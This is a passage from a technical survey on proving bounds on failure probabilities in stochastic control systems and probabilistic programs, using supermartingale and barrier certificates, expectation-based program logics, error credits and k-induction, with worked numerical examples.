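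*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) shows that the guarantee can improve further if V must shrink in expectation by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. Suppose the expected next value is at most γV, with γ below 1, and V needs at least N steps to climb from its starting value to the unsafe level λ. After N steps, the expected value is at most γᴺ times its starting value, so the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ. With λ = 10, γ = 0.99 and N = 20, this lowers the bound from 10% to about 8.2%.

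One can also use two separate functions, which helps when the run may never reach the target. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues do this to prove a lower bound on the probability that the gambler described earlier is ruined. They choose an upper limit y for the fortune x. The distance y − x falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the fortune reaches either 0 or y with probability 1. The barrier function from the previous section bounds the probability of reaching y, and all remaining runs end in ruin. For a gambler who starts with 10, this gives a ruin probability of at least 0.62 with y = 50 and at least 0.6702 with y = 200. The true value is about 0.6703. However, raising y from 50 to 200 also raises the upper bound on the expected number of steps to reach 0 or y from 2,000 to 9,500.

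Reaching a target also differs from staying there. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) covers both for continuous-time systems, using the expected rate of change of V in place of its post-expectation. If V starts at or below α and is at least β on unsafe states, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − α/β. Inside the target, V keeps falling in expectation until it reaches a lower level α′. From then on, the system stays in the target with probability at least 1 − α′/β′, where β′ is a level that V must exceed before the system can leave. If β is ten times α and β′ is ten times α′, both probabilities are at least 0.9.

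### Temporal-logic properties

Some requirements concern the whole of an infinite run, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The ω-regular properties are those that a finite automaton can check as it follows the run. They include every formula of linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". Adding the automaton's state to the system's turns any such property into a finite list of pairs of sets (A, B), where for each pair the run must visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. A Streett supermartingale proves this for one pair. In expectation, it falls by at least a fixed amount at states in A but not B, rises by at most a limited amount in B, and does not rise elsewhere. It must stay nonnegative, and endless visits to A without further visits to B would eventually make it negative. Abate and colleagues (2025) add a barrier function for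 a region where these conditions hold, which gives the first such certificates for probabilities below 1. For the gambler starting with 50, they show that the fortune eventually stays at 100 or above forever, without first dropping below 10, with probability between 0.80 and 0.81.

These certificates cannot prove every true property. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) describe a casino with unlimited credit where gamblers bet on a fair coin while solvent and on an unfavorable one while in debt. Every gambler eventually falls into debt for good, but earlier certificates with ordinary numerical values cannot prove this because the expected time until the first debt is infinite. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) had solved the problem for properties that hold with probability 1 by using certificates whose values are probability distributions, but these are hard to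 find automatically. Abate and Ichtchenko return to ordinary numbers by splitting the proof into parts. In the casino, one function shows that a gambler in debt has a chance below 1 of ever becoming solvent again, and another shows that a solvent gambler is certain to fall into debt. When the states can be listed, as the whole numbers can, their method can certify every ω-regular property that holds with probability 1 and bound the probability of any other from below as closely as desired. It remains open whether such a complete rule exists for continuous states, such as a drone's position, and how to automate the search for these certificates. For automated searches using fixed templates, *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports that relaxing the requirement that V be non-negative substantially raises the success rate.

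## Systems for which no useful certificate without a time limit exists

A system can be very reliable from hour to hour and still be certain to fail eventually. Every safety certificate for such a system is at least 1 at every state, so it gives no useful bound on the probability of ever failing. Such systems are common in control engineering because engineers usually model noise with a Gaussian distribution, which allows arbitrarily large disturbances at every step.

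### Why failure becomes certain

Suppose there are a number of steps m and a probability δ > 0 such that, from every safe state, the system leaves the safe set within m steps with probability at least δ. A run then survives its first m steps with probability at most 1 − δ. If it survives, it is again at a safe state, so the same limit applies to the next m steps. Therefore

P(no failure within km steps) ≤ (1 − δ)^k,

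which goes to 0 as k grows. The probability of ever failing is 1 from every state, and since a valid certificate is never below that probability, it is at least 1 everywhere. A better search or a larger neural network cannot change this.

For example, let the state be a single number x that a controller pulls towards 0. Its next value is 0.9x + w, where w is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. Leaving the safe set from x = 0 in one step requires a disturbance of at least ten standard deviations, which has probability about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The probability is higher from every other safe state, so the argument applies with m = 1 and this δ. Failure usually comes much sooner than δ suggests, because moderate disturbances in the same direction add up. The average time to failure is somewhat more than 100,000 steps, or about three hours at ten steps a second.

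The same obstacle appears at the lowest point of a certificate V. Suppose V is continuous and below 1 somewhere. Since V is at least 1 outside the safe set, it takes its lowest value at some safe state s. The expected value of V after one step from s cannot exceed V(s), and no state has a lower value, so V must equal V(s) at almost every state the system can move to from s. But Gaussian noise can move x anywhere, including outside the safe set, where V is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption that V(s) is below 1.

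Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, state that for sufficiently smooth dynamics, no supermartingale exists unless the noise goes to zero near the desired resting point. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, credit Kushner's 1967 book with a similar statement about bounded sets where the noise does not vanish. Taken literally, both statements are too strong, since the constant function 1 is a supermartingale for every system. For such systems, no certificate can be lower at the starting state than on the unsafe set, though even this depends on the type of noise. Steinhardt and Tedrake work mainly with Gaussian noise, and some systems with bounded noise never fail.

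### What restores an unbounded guarantee

If w always lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then x never leaves the safe set, because |0.9x + w| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The function that is 0 on the safe set and 1 outside it is then a certificate that the probability of failure is 0.

This guarantee has no margin for larger disturbances. Suppose instead that w is uniformly distributed between −0.11 and 0.11. The system cannot leave the safe set from x = 0 in one step, but 29 consecutive disturbances above 0.105 will take it past 1 from any safe x ≥ 0. By symmetry, 29 consecutive disturbances below −0.105 will take it past −1 from any safe x < 0. Such a sequence has a tiny but fixed probability, so the argument applies with m = 29 and failure is certain. Increasing the largest disturbance by 10% therefore raises the probability of ever failing from 0 to 1. An engineer who relies on bounded noise needs good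 evidence for the exact bound.

Other features of a system can also make an unbounded guarantee possible:

- The noise may vanish at the resting point. If the next value is 0.9x + wx, with w Gaussian as before, the expected next value of x² is 0.82x², so x² is a certificate. From x = 0.5, the probability of ever leaving is at most 0.25, and x⁴ improves this to 0.0625.
- Runs may enter a safe region that they cannot leave, as when the server empties its queue and shuts down. No δ above zero works for states in such a region.
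- The task may end. A ranking supermartingale can bound the expected number of steps, which limits the total risk even if single runs have no maximum length.
- The safe set may be unbounded, with runs that tend to move away from danger. The gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.51 and starts with 10 avoids ruin forever with probability 0.33, although the bets never get smaller. The richer the gambler, the longer ruin takes, so no single pair of m and δ works for every fortune.

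### Bounds that grow with the horizon

If none of these features is present, one can still bound the probability of failure over a finite horizon. In the Gaussian example, the expected next value of x² is 0.81x² + 0.01. This is below x² when |x| is above 0.23, but closer to 0 the noise adds more to x² than the controller removes. The largest expected increase is 0.01, at x = 0.

Steinhardt and Tedrake call a function whose expected value rises by at most c per step a c-martingale. As before, let V be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on unsafe states. Then

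P(failure within T steps) ≤ V(s) + cT.

As in the proof of the supermartingale bound, we freeze the run when it fails. The expected value of V after T steps is then at most V(s) + cT, and Markov's inequality gives the bound. If the permitted rise varies from step to step, the sum of the permitted rises replaces cT.

The union bound is a special case. If V is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then c is the largest one-step probability of failure. Other choices of V can do much better, as these bounds for the Gaussian example starting at x = 0 show:

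| Function on the safe set | Largest expected rise per step | Steps until the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the union bound) | 0.16 | about 6 |
| x² | 0.01 | 100 |
| (e^(7.75x²) − 1)/(e^7.75 − 1) | 0.00005 | about 19,500 |

The bound from x² is 0.01T, so it gives no information from step 100 onwards. The true probability of leaving within 100 steps is at most 0.0013. This follows directly from the distribution of x, which is Gaussian at each step with a standard deviation of at most 0.23.

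Steinhardt and Tedrake use convex optimisation to search for exponential functions like the one in the last row. These functions suit Gaussian noise, which makes large deviations exponentially rare, because they stay very low over most of the safe set and rise steeply near the edge.

In one test, Steinhardt and Tedrake balanced a simulated pendulum upright and bounded the probability that it would tilt by more than 30 degrees within an hour, or 360,000 steps. The bound was below 1 in 1,000 for a fairly large region of starting states. A separate estimate, for a linear approximation of the pendulum, gave failure probabilities of around 10⁻¹⁰ near the upright position, so the bound was very loose there. But they argue that engineers care more about which starting states succeed at least 99% of the time, and the two methods roughly agreed on those states.

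Results were more mixed for a rimless wheel, a set of spokes that rolls down an uneven slope and serves as a simple model of walking. The wheel takes about 643,600 impacts on average to stop. A per-step argument gives a lower bound of 313 on that average. With a Gaussian approximation of the noise, the exponential method bounded the probability of stopping below 50% for 12,647 impacts. When Steinhardt and Tedrake modelled the noise without that approximation, the bound held for only 50 impacts, a weaker result than the per-step argument gave.

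### Sharper bounds for a finite horizon

Kushner's bound is sharper than the one that adds the worst possible rise at every step, because it uses the fact that x² falls in expectation when x is far from 0. In the example, the expected next value of x² is at most 0.99x² + 0.01, so the expected next value of 1 − x² is at least 0.99(1 − x²).

Let h be 1 − x² while the run is safe and 0 after it has left. Leaving replaces a negative value of 1 − x² with 0, which can only raise the average, so h loses at most 1% of its value per step in expectation. Starting from x = 0, its expected value after T steps is at least 0.99^T. But h is never above 1 and is 0 on every failed run, so its expected value cannot exceed the probability of survival. Hence

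P(failure within T steps) ≤ 1 − 0.99^T.

After 100 steps this is 0.63, while the c-martingale bound is 1. In general, if the expected next value of V is at most (1 − β)V + β at every safe state, with β between 0 and 1, the bound is 1 − (1 − V(s))(1 − β)^T. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Xue, 2024) gives both this bound and the c-martingale bound. This bound has the same form as the formula for independent failures, and for any β above zero it tends to 1 as T grows.

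Santoyo and colleagues use the continuous-time version, in which the permitted rise depends on the current value of V. They tested it on a one-dimensional system over one second, using degree-16 polynomials. Their bounds were tighter than those from exponential c-martingales, especially under strong noise, where the c-martingale bounds reached 1 or more.

Finite-horizon bounds also fit the ordinary supermartingale rule if the state includes a clock. Suppose V rises by at most c per step in expectation, and t steps of a horizon T have passed. Then V + c(T − t) never rises in expectation, because c(T − t) falls by c each step. Its initial value is V(s) + cT, which is the c-martingale bound. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) applies the same idea in continuous time when V's expected rate of increase is at most aV + b, but also rescales V.

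A limit on risk can also determine which starting states are acceptable. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) gives an example in which an adversary moves a level at each step by no more than a random number between 0 and 0.2. To keep the probability of passing 20 within N steps below 25%, the paper's bound requires a starting level of at most 5 − N/10, which is 4.6 for four steps and 0 for fifty.

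### A mistaken proof of permanent safety

For systems without noise, engineers often use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and 0 on its boundary. If the controller keeps the rate of change of h at or above −h, then h shrinks no faster than exponentially and never reaches 0. A 2021 paper, *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, replaced the rate of change in this condition with its expected value and concluded that a noisy system would stay safe forever with probability 1.

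*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) uses Brownian motion, a continuous random walk without drift, to refute the claim that these functions guarantee safety with probability 1. The condition on a barrier function h is that its expected rate of change is at least −h(x) at every safe state x. Let the safe set be x ≥ 0 and let h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is at least −x throughout the safe set, so the condition holds. But a Brownian motion that starts at 0 is negative at any given later time with probability 1/2. The paper lists five papers that had used the false guarantee.

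The error is in the original proof's induction, which divides time into intervals at the moments when h crosses a chosen level and shows that a bound on h carries over from each interval to the next. This covers all time only if the crossing times go to infinity. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after reaching it, so all the crossing times coincide and the induction doesn't cover any time after that moment.

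In the Gaussian example, the function h = 1 − x² satisfies a discrete version of the condition in Kushner's argument. It loses at most 1% per step in expectation, so the probability of surviving T steps is at least 0.99^T. The average of h can stay high even after some runs have failed, because other runs are very safe. Another paper had used the same kind of function but, as So and colleagues point out, claimed safety only for a finite time.

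They also give a new proof for reciprocal barrier functions, such as 1/h, which become infinite at the boundary. If the expected rate of increase of such a function is suitably bounded, the system stays safe with probability 1. This requires the controller's push away from the boundary to grow roughly in proportion to σ²/h, where σ² measures the strength of the noise in h. Unless the noise fades near the boundary, the push must become infinitely strong there.

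A push that grows infinitely strong near the boundary may still not keep the system safe. So et al. consider cases where the drift of h, divided by σ², is a power of 1/h. If this ratio is 1/√h and the noise does not vanish, the system still reaches the boundary with positive probability, but if the ratio is 1/(2h), it never does. Real motors have a maximum force, so a machine in a bounded safe region with persistent Gaussian noise is still certain to fail eventually.

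### When a search for a certificate fails

Failing to find a certificate does not prove that a system is unsafe. For example, if w is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the system never fails, but x² rises on average by up to 0.0033 per step near 0, so its c-martingale bound reaches 1 after 300 steps. Proving that a system is unsafe requires a lower bound on the probability of failure.

Xue proves such bounds with a function v that is never above some number M and rises in expectation by at least β > 0 from every safe state. The probability of leaving the safe set within N steps is then at least

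1 − (M − v(s))/(β(N + 1)).

This tends to 1, so finding such a function proves that no useful certificate without a time limit exists. M − v is a ranking supermartingale, because it is non-negative and falls in expectation by at least β per step until the system fails.

For example, suppose x starts at 0 and moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, with no controller. The expected value of x² rises by exactly 0.01 per step, and x² is at most 1.21 when x first leaves the safe set. By the formula, x leaves within 1,209 steps with probability at least 90%. With Gaussian noise, x² has no upper bound when x leaves the safe set, so this version of the rule does not apply. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions that allow unbounded functions, including polynomials on unbounded state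 spaces.

Other work examines whether a certificate must exist whenever a system is safe enough. In principle one always does, because the true probability of failure is itself a certificate. But that function may be discontinuous, so the practical question is whether a certificate of a convenient kind also exists. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for discrete-time systems over an unbounded horizon by relaxing the equations that link a state's probability to those of its successors. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) treats continuous certificates for reaching a target safely, and describes results of this kind for stochastic systems as comparatively little studied.

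Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, covers bounded safe regions where the noise never vanishes in any direction. The certificate v(x, t) depends on the state x and the time remaining t. It must be at least 0 when no time remains and at least 1 on the boundary, and it must not rise in expectation as the system evolves and t decreases. For a full horizon T, v(x, T) is then an upper bound on the probability of failure from x. Conversely, if this probability is strictly below a threshold ε from every starting state, and the region's boundary is smooth enough, some polynomial certificate proves the bound ε. If the system and sets are described by polynomials, searching through increasing degrees eventually finds such a certificate, under standard algebraic assumptions.

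Xue tests this on Brownian motion that starts within 0.1 of the centre of the interval from −1 to 1. The exact probability of leaving the interval within one unit of time is at most 0.634. Xue proved a bound of 0.8 with polynomials of degree 4, 0.7 with degree 8 and 0.66 with degree 16. Over longer horizons even the best bound approaches 1, because the probability of staying inside, starting from the centre, falls from 37% after one unit of time to about 6 in a million after ten. The theorem also gives no upper limit on the degree needed. The bound of 0.66 is true, but the search for a proof failed at every even degree from 4 to 14.

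## Certificates as loop invariants in expectation-based program logics

A controller is usually one part of a larger program, in which other code chooses its starting state and more code may run after it. Bounding the probability that the whole program fails requires combining the controller's certificate with facts about the surrounding code. The weakest pre-expectation calculus is a program logic for doing this. It derives expected values from the text of a program, and its rule for loops has the same conditions as a safety certificate.

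### Expected values from program text

In the 1970s Edsger Dijkstra showed how to work backwards through a program, from a condition that should hold at the end to the condition that must hold at the start. Dexter Kozen, and later Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan, extended this to programs that draw random numbers. They replaced each condition with a function that assigns a non-negative number or infinity to every state.

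Let C be a program and f such a function. The weakest pre-expectation wp[C](f) is the expected value of f at the end of C, as a function of the starting state. Runs that never end count as 0. If f is 1 in states where an error has occurred and 0 elsewhere, wp[C](f) is the probability that C ends with an error. (Papers on the calculus call f itself the "postexpectation", whereas the post-expectation in earlier sections is an expected value.)

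Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2019), in *Aiming Low Is Harder*, list the rules for programs without loops:

| Program | wp of the program for f |
|---|---|
| skip (do nothing) | f |
| x := E | f with E in place of x |
| {C₁} [p] {C₂} (run C₁ with probability p, otherwise C₂) | p × wp[C₁](f) + (1 − p) × wp[C₂](f) |
| if A then C₁ else C₂ | wp[C₁](f) where A is true, wp[C₂](f) where A is false |
| C₁; C₂ (run C₁, then C₂) | wp[C₁](wp[C₂](f)) |

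For example, one step of the queue server is the program {n := n − 1} [3/4] {n := n + 2}. Its wp for f = n/5 is 3/4 × (n − 1)/5 + 1/4 × (n + 2)/5 = (n − 1/4)/5, which is the earlier post-expectation X[f]. In general, if C is the code of one step, wp[C](V) and X[V] are the same function. If the program doubles the queue before this step, the rule for sequences replaces n with 2n, which gives (2n − 1/4)/5.

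### The invariant rule for loops

A run of the loop "while A do C" either stops at once or executes C and then faces the same loop again. For any function I, let

- Φ(I)(s) = f(s) if A is false at s;
- Φ(I)(s) = wp[C](I)(s) if A is true at s.

The wp of the loop is the least fixed point of Φ because runs that never end contribute 0, while larger fixed points can give them positive value.

The rule for bounding it from above bears the name Park induction, after the computer scientist David Park:

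If Φ(I) ≤ I at every state, then wp[while A do C](f) ≤ I.

Such a function I is a quantitative loop invariant. It is at least f wherever the loop has stopped, and one pass through the loop body does not raise it in expectation. The rule is sound by the fixed-point argument given earlier for certificates. A suitable I may be hard to find, but checking one requires reasoning about only one pass through the body, however long the loop runs.

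Hark and colleagues give the example of a loop that keeps adding 1 to b until a fair coin stops it:

while a ≠ 0 do {a := 0} [1/2] {b := b + 1}

To bound the expected final value of b, let I be b + 1 while the loop is running and b after it stops. From a running state, one pass is equally likely to stop the loop, leaving I equal to b, or to increase b by 1 and continue, making I equal to the old b + 2. The average is b + 1, the same as before the pass. The expected final value of b is therefore at most its starting value plus 1, although b has no upper limit.

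To turn a safety certificate into an invariant, write the controller as a loop that stops when it fails:

while the state is safe do C

Let f be 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so that it measures "has failed". The wp of the loop is then the probability of ever failing, and the conditions match line by line:

| Condition on the invariant I | Condition on the certificate V |
|---|---|
| I takes values from 0 to infinity | V(s) ≥ 0 at every state |
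| Where the loop has stopped, f ≤ I, and f is 1 there | V(s) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state |
| Where the loop is running, wp[C](I) ≤ I | X[V](s) ≤ V(s) at every other state |

If the loop can also stop safely, f is 0 at those endpoints, so the rule requires only that I not be negative there.

### Bounding the probability of staying safe

Using wp directly to measure safety fails because wp counts only runs that end. A controller that runs forever without an accident therefore has a wp of 0 for "has not failed". The weakest liberal pre-expectation, wlp, also counts runs that never end. For f between 0 and 1, wlp[C](f) is wp[C](f) plus the probability that C never ends. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (Batz, Katoen and colleagues, 2025) presents both calculi. Their rules for programs without loops are the same, except for a command that deliberately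 never ends, for which wp is 0 and wlp is 1.

The wlp of a loop is the greatest fixed point of Φ instead of the least. This reverses the invariant rule, so if J lies between 0 and 1 and J ≤ Φ(J) at every state, then J is a lower bound on the wlp.

Let J = 1 − V, where V is a certificate capped at 1. At unsafe states J is 0, which is also the value of "has not failed". At safe states the expected value of J after one step is 1 − X[V], which is at least 1 − V = J. So J passes the test, and from any state s the system avoids failure forever with probability at least 1 − V(s). Zhi and colleagues state the guarantee from their neural barrier functions in this form, with a separate bound for each starting state.

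### A loop with faults

Suppose a program has to copy ten files. Each attempt crashes the program with probability 0.001. Otherwise it copies the next file with probability 1/2 or makes no progress and tries again. If i is the number of files copied so far, the program is:

```
i := 0; failed := false;
while i < 10 and not failed do
    {failed := true} [0.001] { {i := i + 1} [1/2] {skip} }
```

The loop has no maximum number of passes, so the loop rule of the logic aHL gives no bound. But the risk should shrink as fewer files remain, which suggests an invariant proportional to 10 − i. Let I be 1 after a crash and β(10 − i) otherwise, for some number β. Working backwards through the body from a state with i files copied:

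1. If the attempt copies a file, I becomes β(9 − i). If it makes no progress, I stays at β(10 − i).
2. These are equally likely, so their average is β(9.5 − i).
3. Including the crash, the expected value of I after one pass is 0.001 + 0.999 × β(9.5 − i).

This must be at most β(10 − i) for every i from 0 to 9, which simplifies to

0.001 ≤ β × (0.4995 + 0.001 × (10 − i)).

The condition is strictest when one file remains, at i = 9, so the smallest β that works is 0.001/0.5005, about 0.001998. A program started from i = 0 therefore crashes with probability at most 10β, about 0.01998.

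This β is the exact probability of a crash before the next successful copy, because an attempt that neither crashes nor copies a file changes nothing, and any other attempt is a crash with probability 0.001/(0.001 + 0.4995). The exact probability of a crash before all ten files are copied is therefore 1 − (1 − β)¹⁰, or about 0.0198. The linear invariant adds β for each of the ten files, so it is a union bound over files rather than attempts. It gives the same result as the failure budget described earlier, since the expected number of attempts is at most 10/0.5005, or 19.98, and each has a 0.001 probability of crashing.

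In other loops, a failure can occur only at the exit. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2025) describes a patient who is sick with probability 0.9. Each round of medicine cures the disease with probability 0.25, and a test that follows is right 95% of the time. Doctors continue until the probability that the patient is still sick, given all test results, is at most a chosen threshold q. Treatment may go on for any number of rounds, but the probability of discharging a sick patient is at most q. The constant q works as the invariant during treatment because another round leaves it unchanged and the stopping rule ensures that the probability of sickness at discharge is at most q. The state includes the doctors' beliefs about the patient, so an invariant can also depend on those beliefs.

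### Combining a certificate with other code

Suppose the copying program prepares the queue server. If the copying succeeds, the server starts with one job with probability 0.9 or four jobs with probability 0.1, and then runs indefinitely. Under the rule for sequences, we first bound the server's risk, then use that bound as the measured quantity for the code that runs before the server. We can use the certificate n/5 in this calculation in two ways.

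The certificate's value at four jobs is 0.8, so the server overflows with probability at most 0.8. Combining the crash probability p with the later bound b gives p + (1 − p)b. This grows with p, so we can replace p with its upper bound, 0.01998, for a total of 0.01998 + 0.98002 × 0.8, or about 0.80.

The certificate is a function of the state, with value 0.2 for one job and 0.8 for four. The rule for random choice averages these values to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the total falls to about 0.275. The exact probability of a crash or an overflow is 0.166. Keeping the function is worthwhile when dangerous starting states are rare.

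A neural certificate fits into a larger proof in the same way. Once a separate check has shown that the certificate's conditions hold at every state, the rest of the proof needs only upper bounds on its values at states where the controller may start, and doesn't involve the network's weights. The single-number version uses the network's largest value over those states. The version that keeps the function needs an upper bound on the network's average output over the starting distribution, which takes more work but can give a much better bound. If the controller can stop safely and later code then fails with probability at most b, V + b bounds the total risk.

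### Error credits

Programs with pointers, or with functions that take other functions as arguments, need a richer logic than the rules above. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) introduces Eris, a logic that treats the permitted probability of error as a resource that a proof uses up. A proof that starts with ε credits shows that the program crashes or returns a wrong result with probability at most ε. The paper also verifies the soundness of the logic in the proof assistant Coq.

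Credits can depend on values that the program computes, whereas the error bound in aHL cannot. When a program makes a random choice, the proof can assign different amounts of credit to different outcomes, as long as the expected amount does not exceed the amount available before the choice. Suppose a program draws an integer n uniformly from 0 to K and then runs an operation n times, with an error probability of at most ε each time. The proof needs εn credits once n is known, so εK/2 credits are enough at the start. Allowing for the worst case, n = K, would require εK.

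Given a certificate V, the proof holds V(s) credits whenever the system is in state s. Because X[V](s) ≤ V(s), these are enough to provide V(s′) credits for each possible next state s′. In an unsafe state the proof holds at least one full credit, which permits any error because a probability is never above 1. Holding V(s) credits is therefore an invariant of the loop, and it proves that the probability of ever failing from s is at most V(s).

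In the copying program, the proof starts with 10β credits. It assigns 1 credit to the outcome where the program crashes, 9β to the outcome where it copies a file, and 10β to the outcome where it makes no progress. The weighted average is 0.001 + 0.4995 × 9β + 0.4995 × 10β, or about 0.01996, so the initial 0.01998 credits are enough.

Eris, like wlp, counts runs that never end as correct. Aguirre and colleagues also define a version that counts them as errors, and use it to prove that programs end with probability 1. One example is a program that flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Starting with any ε > 0 credits, the proof can assign none to heads and 2ε to tails. Each further tails doubles the credits, so after enough tails they reach 1, which completes the proof. The probability of running forever is therefore at most ε for every ε > 0, so it is 0.

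Proofs can also store credits inside a data structure. If each insertion into a hash table contributes the same amount of credit, a proof can save the surplus from early insertions for later ones, when collisions are more likely. Eris covers only discrete random choices, so it does not directly handle a controller with Gaussian noise.

### Why lower bounds need more

A lower bound on the probability of failure shows how tight a certificate is. Reversing the invariant rule does not give a sound lower bound, because I ≤ Φ(I) does not imply I ≤ wp. The greatest fixed point of Φ also satisfies I ≤ Φ(I), and it may lie above wp, the least fixed point.

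*Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points* (Kura, Unno and Tsukada, 2026) gives the example of a walk on the whole numbers that moves down with probability 1/3 and up with probability 2/3, and stops at 0. Starting from x, it stops with probability (1/2)^x. But the constant function 1 keeps its value at every step, so the reversed rule would imply that the walk is certain to stop.

The reversed rule can also fail for loops that are certain to stop. Hark and colleagues add to the coin-flipping loop a counter k that increases by 1 on every pass. Let I be b + 1 + 2^k while the loop is running and b afterwards. From a running state, half of the runs stop with value b, and the other half continue with value b + 2 + 2^(k+1). The average is b + 1 + 2^k, so I keeps its value in expectation. But the expected final value of b is b + 1, whatever k is. The extra 2^k remains in the average because the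 few runs that continue have ever larger values of I.

Hark and colleagues use the optional stopping theorem from probability theory to show when the reversed rule is valid. The loop body must end with probability 1, and any one of these conditions is then enough:

- From each starting state, the number of passes has a fixed upper limit, and all the values involved are finite.
- The expected number of passes is finite, I equals f wherever the loop has stopped, the expected value of I after one pass is finite, and I changes by at most a constant per pass on average.
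- Both f and I have an upper bound, and the loop stops with probability 1.

The copying program meets the last condition. To get a lower bound of the form γ(10 − i), we reverse the inequality for β. The reversed inequality is strictest at i = 0, where γ can be at most 0.001/0.5095. The probability of a crash is therefore at least 0.0196, and the earlier invariant shows that it is at most 0.01998.

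A safe controller usually never stops, so it meets none of these conditions, but the rule of Kura and colleagues can still apply. Suppose U is an upper bound that passes the ordinary invariant test, and I is a candidate lower bound with I ≤ U and I ≤ Φ(I). Under this rule, I is a valid lower bound if there is a finite, non-negative function R that falls in expectation by at least U(s) at every running state s and is at least U where the loop has stopped.

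R works like a ranking supermartingale, except that the required expected decrease varies with the state. As with a Lyapunov function, the expected decreases have a finite sum, so the expected value of U over runs that have not stopped tends to 0. Those runs' contribution to I therefore also tends to 0, leaving only the contribution from runs that have stopped.

For the walk that tends upwards, U(x) = (1/2)^x passes the invariant test, and R(x) = (3x + 1)/2^x falls by exactly U(x) per step. Taking I = U proves that the walk stops with probability exactly (1/2)^x. Kura and colleagues also built a tool that searches for such proofs, but it cannot find this one because it does not handle exponential functions. Their rule fails for some programs that stop with probability 1 but take infinitely long on average.

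### Functions that fail the one-step test

A true upper bound can fail the invariant test if its shape is too simple. Suppose a certificate for the queue has value a for one or two jobs and b for three or four. From two jobs the queue goes to one or four, so the test requires 3a/4 + b/4 ≤ a, which means b ≤ a. From four jobs it goes to three or six, so the test requires 3b/4 + 1/4 ≤ b, which means b ≥ 1. Together these give a ≥ b ≥ 1, so no certificate of this shape gives a useful bound.

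A technique called k-induction relaxes the test. *The Algebra of Iterative Constructions* (2026) gives the general form. For one extra round, let W be the smaller of V and Φ(V) at each state. If Φ(W) ≤ V everywhere, then V is an upper bound on the least fixed point of Φ. Each further round replaces W with the smaller of V and Φ(W) at each state before the final comparison. With no extra rounds, W is V and the method is Park induction.

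For the queue, a = 0.28 and b = 0.6 pass the test with one extra round:

| Jobs | V | Φ(V) | W | Φ(W) | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.263 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.460 | 0.413 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.595 | 0.560 |

V fails the ordinary test at two and four jobs, where Φ(V) is greater than V. But Φ(W) is at most V in every row, so V is a valid bound.

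This is because W passes the ordinary test. Since W ≤ V and Φ preserves order, Φ(W) ≤ Φ(V). The new test also requires Φ(W) ≤ V, so Φ(W) is at most the smaller of Φ(V) and V, which is W. Thus k-induction finds an ordinary invariant W that may be more complicated than the original V. W also gives better bounds. For example, with three jobs at the start, it gives 0.46, while n/5 gives 0.6.

Taking the smaller of two functions makes the check harder, because it splits the states into regions with different formulas, and each further round can split them again. *Piecewise Analysis of Probabilistic Programs via k-Induction* (2024) proves that two earlier versions of the technique are equivalent.

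Control theorists use the same name for a different relaxation. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, describe a barrier function that is only a c-martingale from step to step but must not have risen in expectation after k steps. If it starts at or below λ, the probability of ever failing is at most

kλ + k(k − 1)c/2.

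The proof splits the run into k sequences, each containing every k-th state. The barrier function is a supermartingale along each sequence, so Ville's inequality applies to each, and the union bound adds the k resulting bounds. This version weakens the bound, unlike the one for program logics. With k = 2, λ = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the bound is 0.21 instead of 0.1.

Oumer and colleagues relax the conditions further by using several functions in turn. In one example, the state starts between 2 and 2.3, roughly halves at each step, and must avoid the interval from 1.6 to 1.9. A single cubic polynomial gives a lower bound of 0.006 on the probability of safety, a single polynomial of degree ten gives 0.389, and three cubics combined with k-induction for k = 2 give 0.395. All these bounds are very loose, because the first step takes the state to around 1, almost always jumping over the unsafe interval.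 For neural barrier functions, Zhi and colleagues report that k-inductive conditions reduce the computation needed for verification by 25% on average.

### What automated verifiers do

Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026) present *Caesar*, an open-source verifier that automates the checks in this section. A user writes the program, the bound to prove and an invariant for each loop. Caesar works backwards through the code and turns the proof into a formula about real numbers. It passes the formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which searches for a state that violates it. If no such state exists, the bound holds, but Z3 may fail to decide whether one exists.

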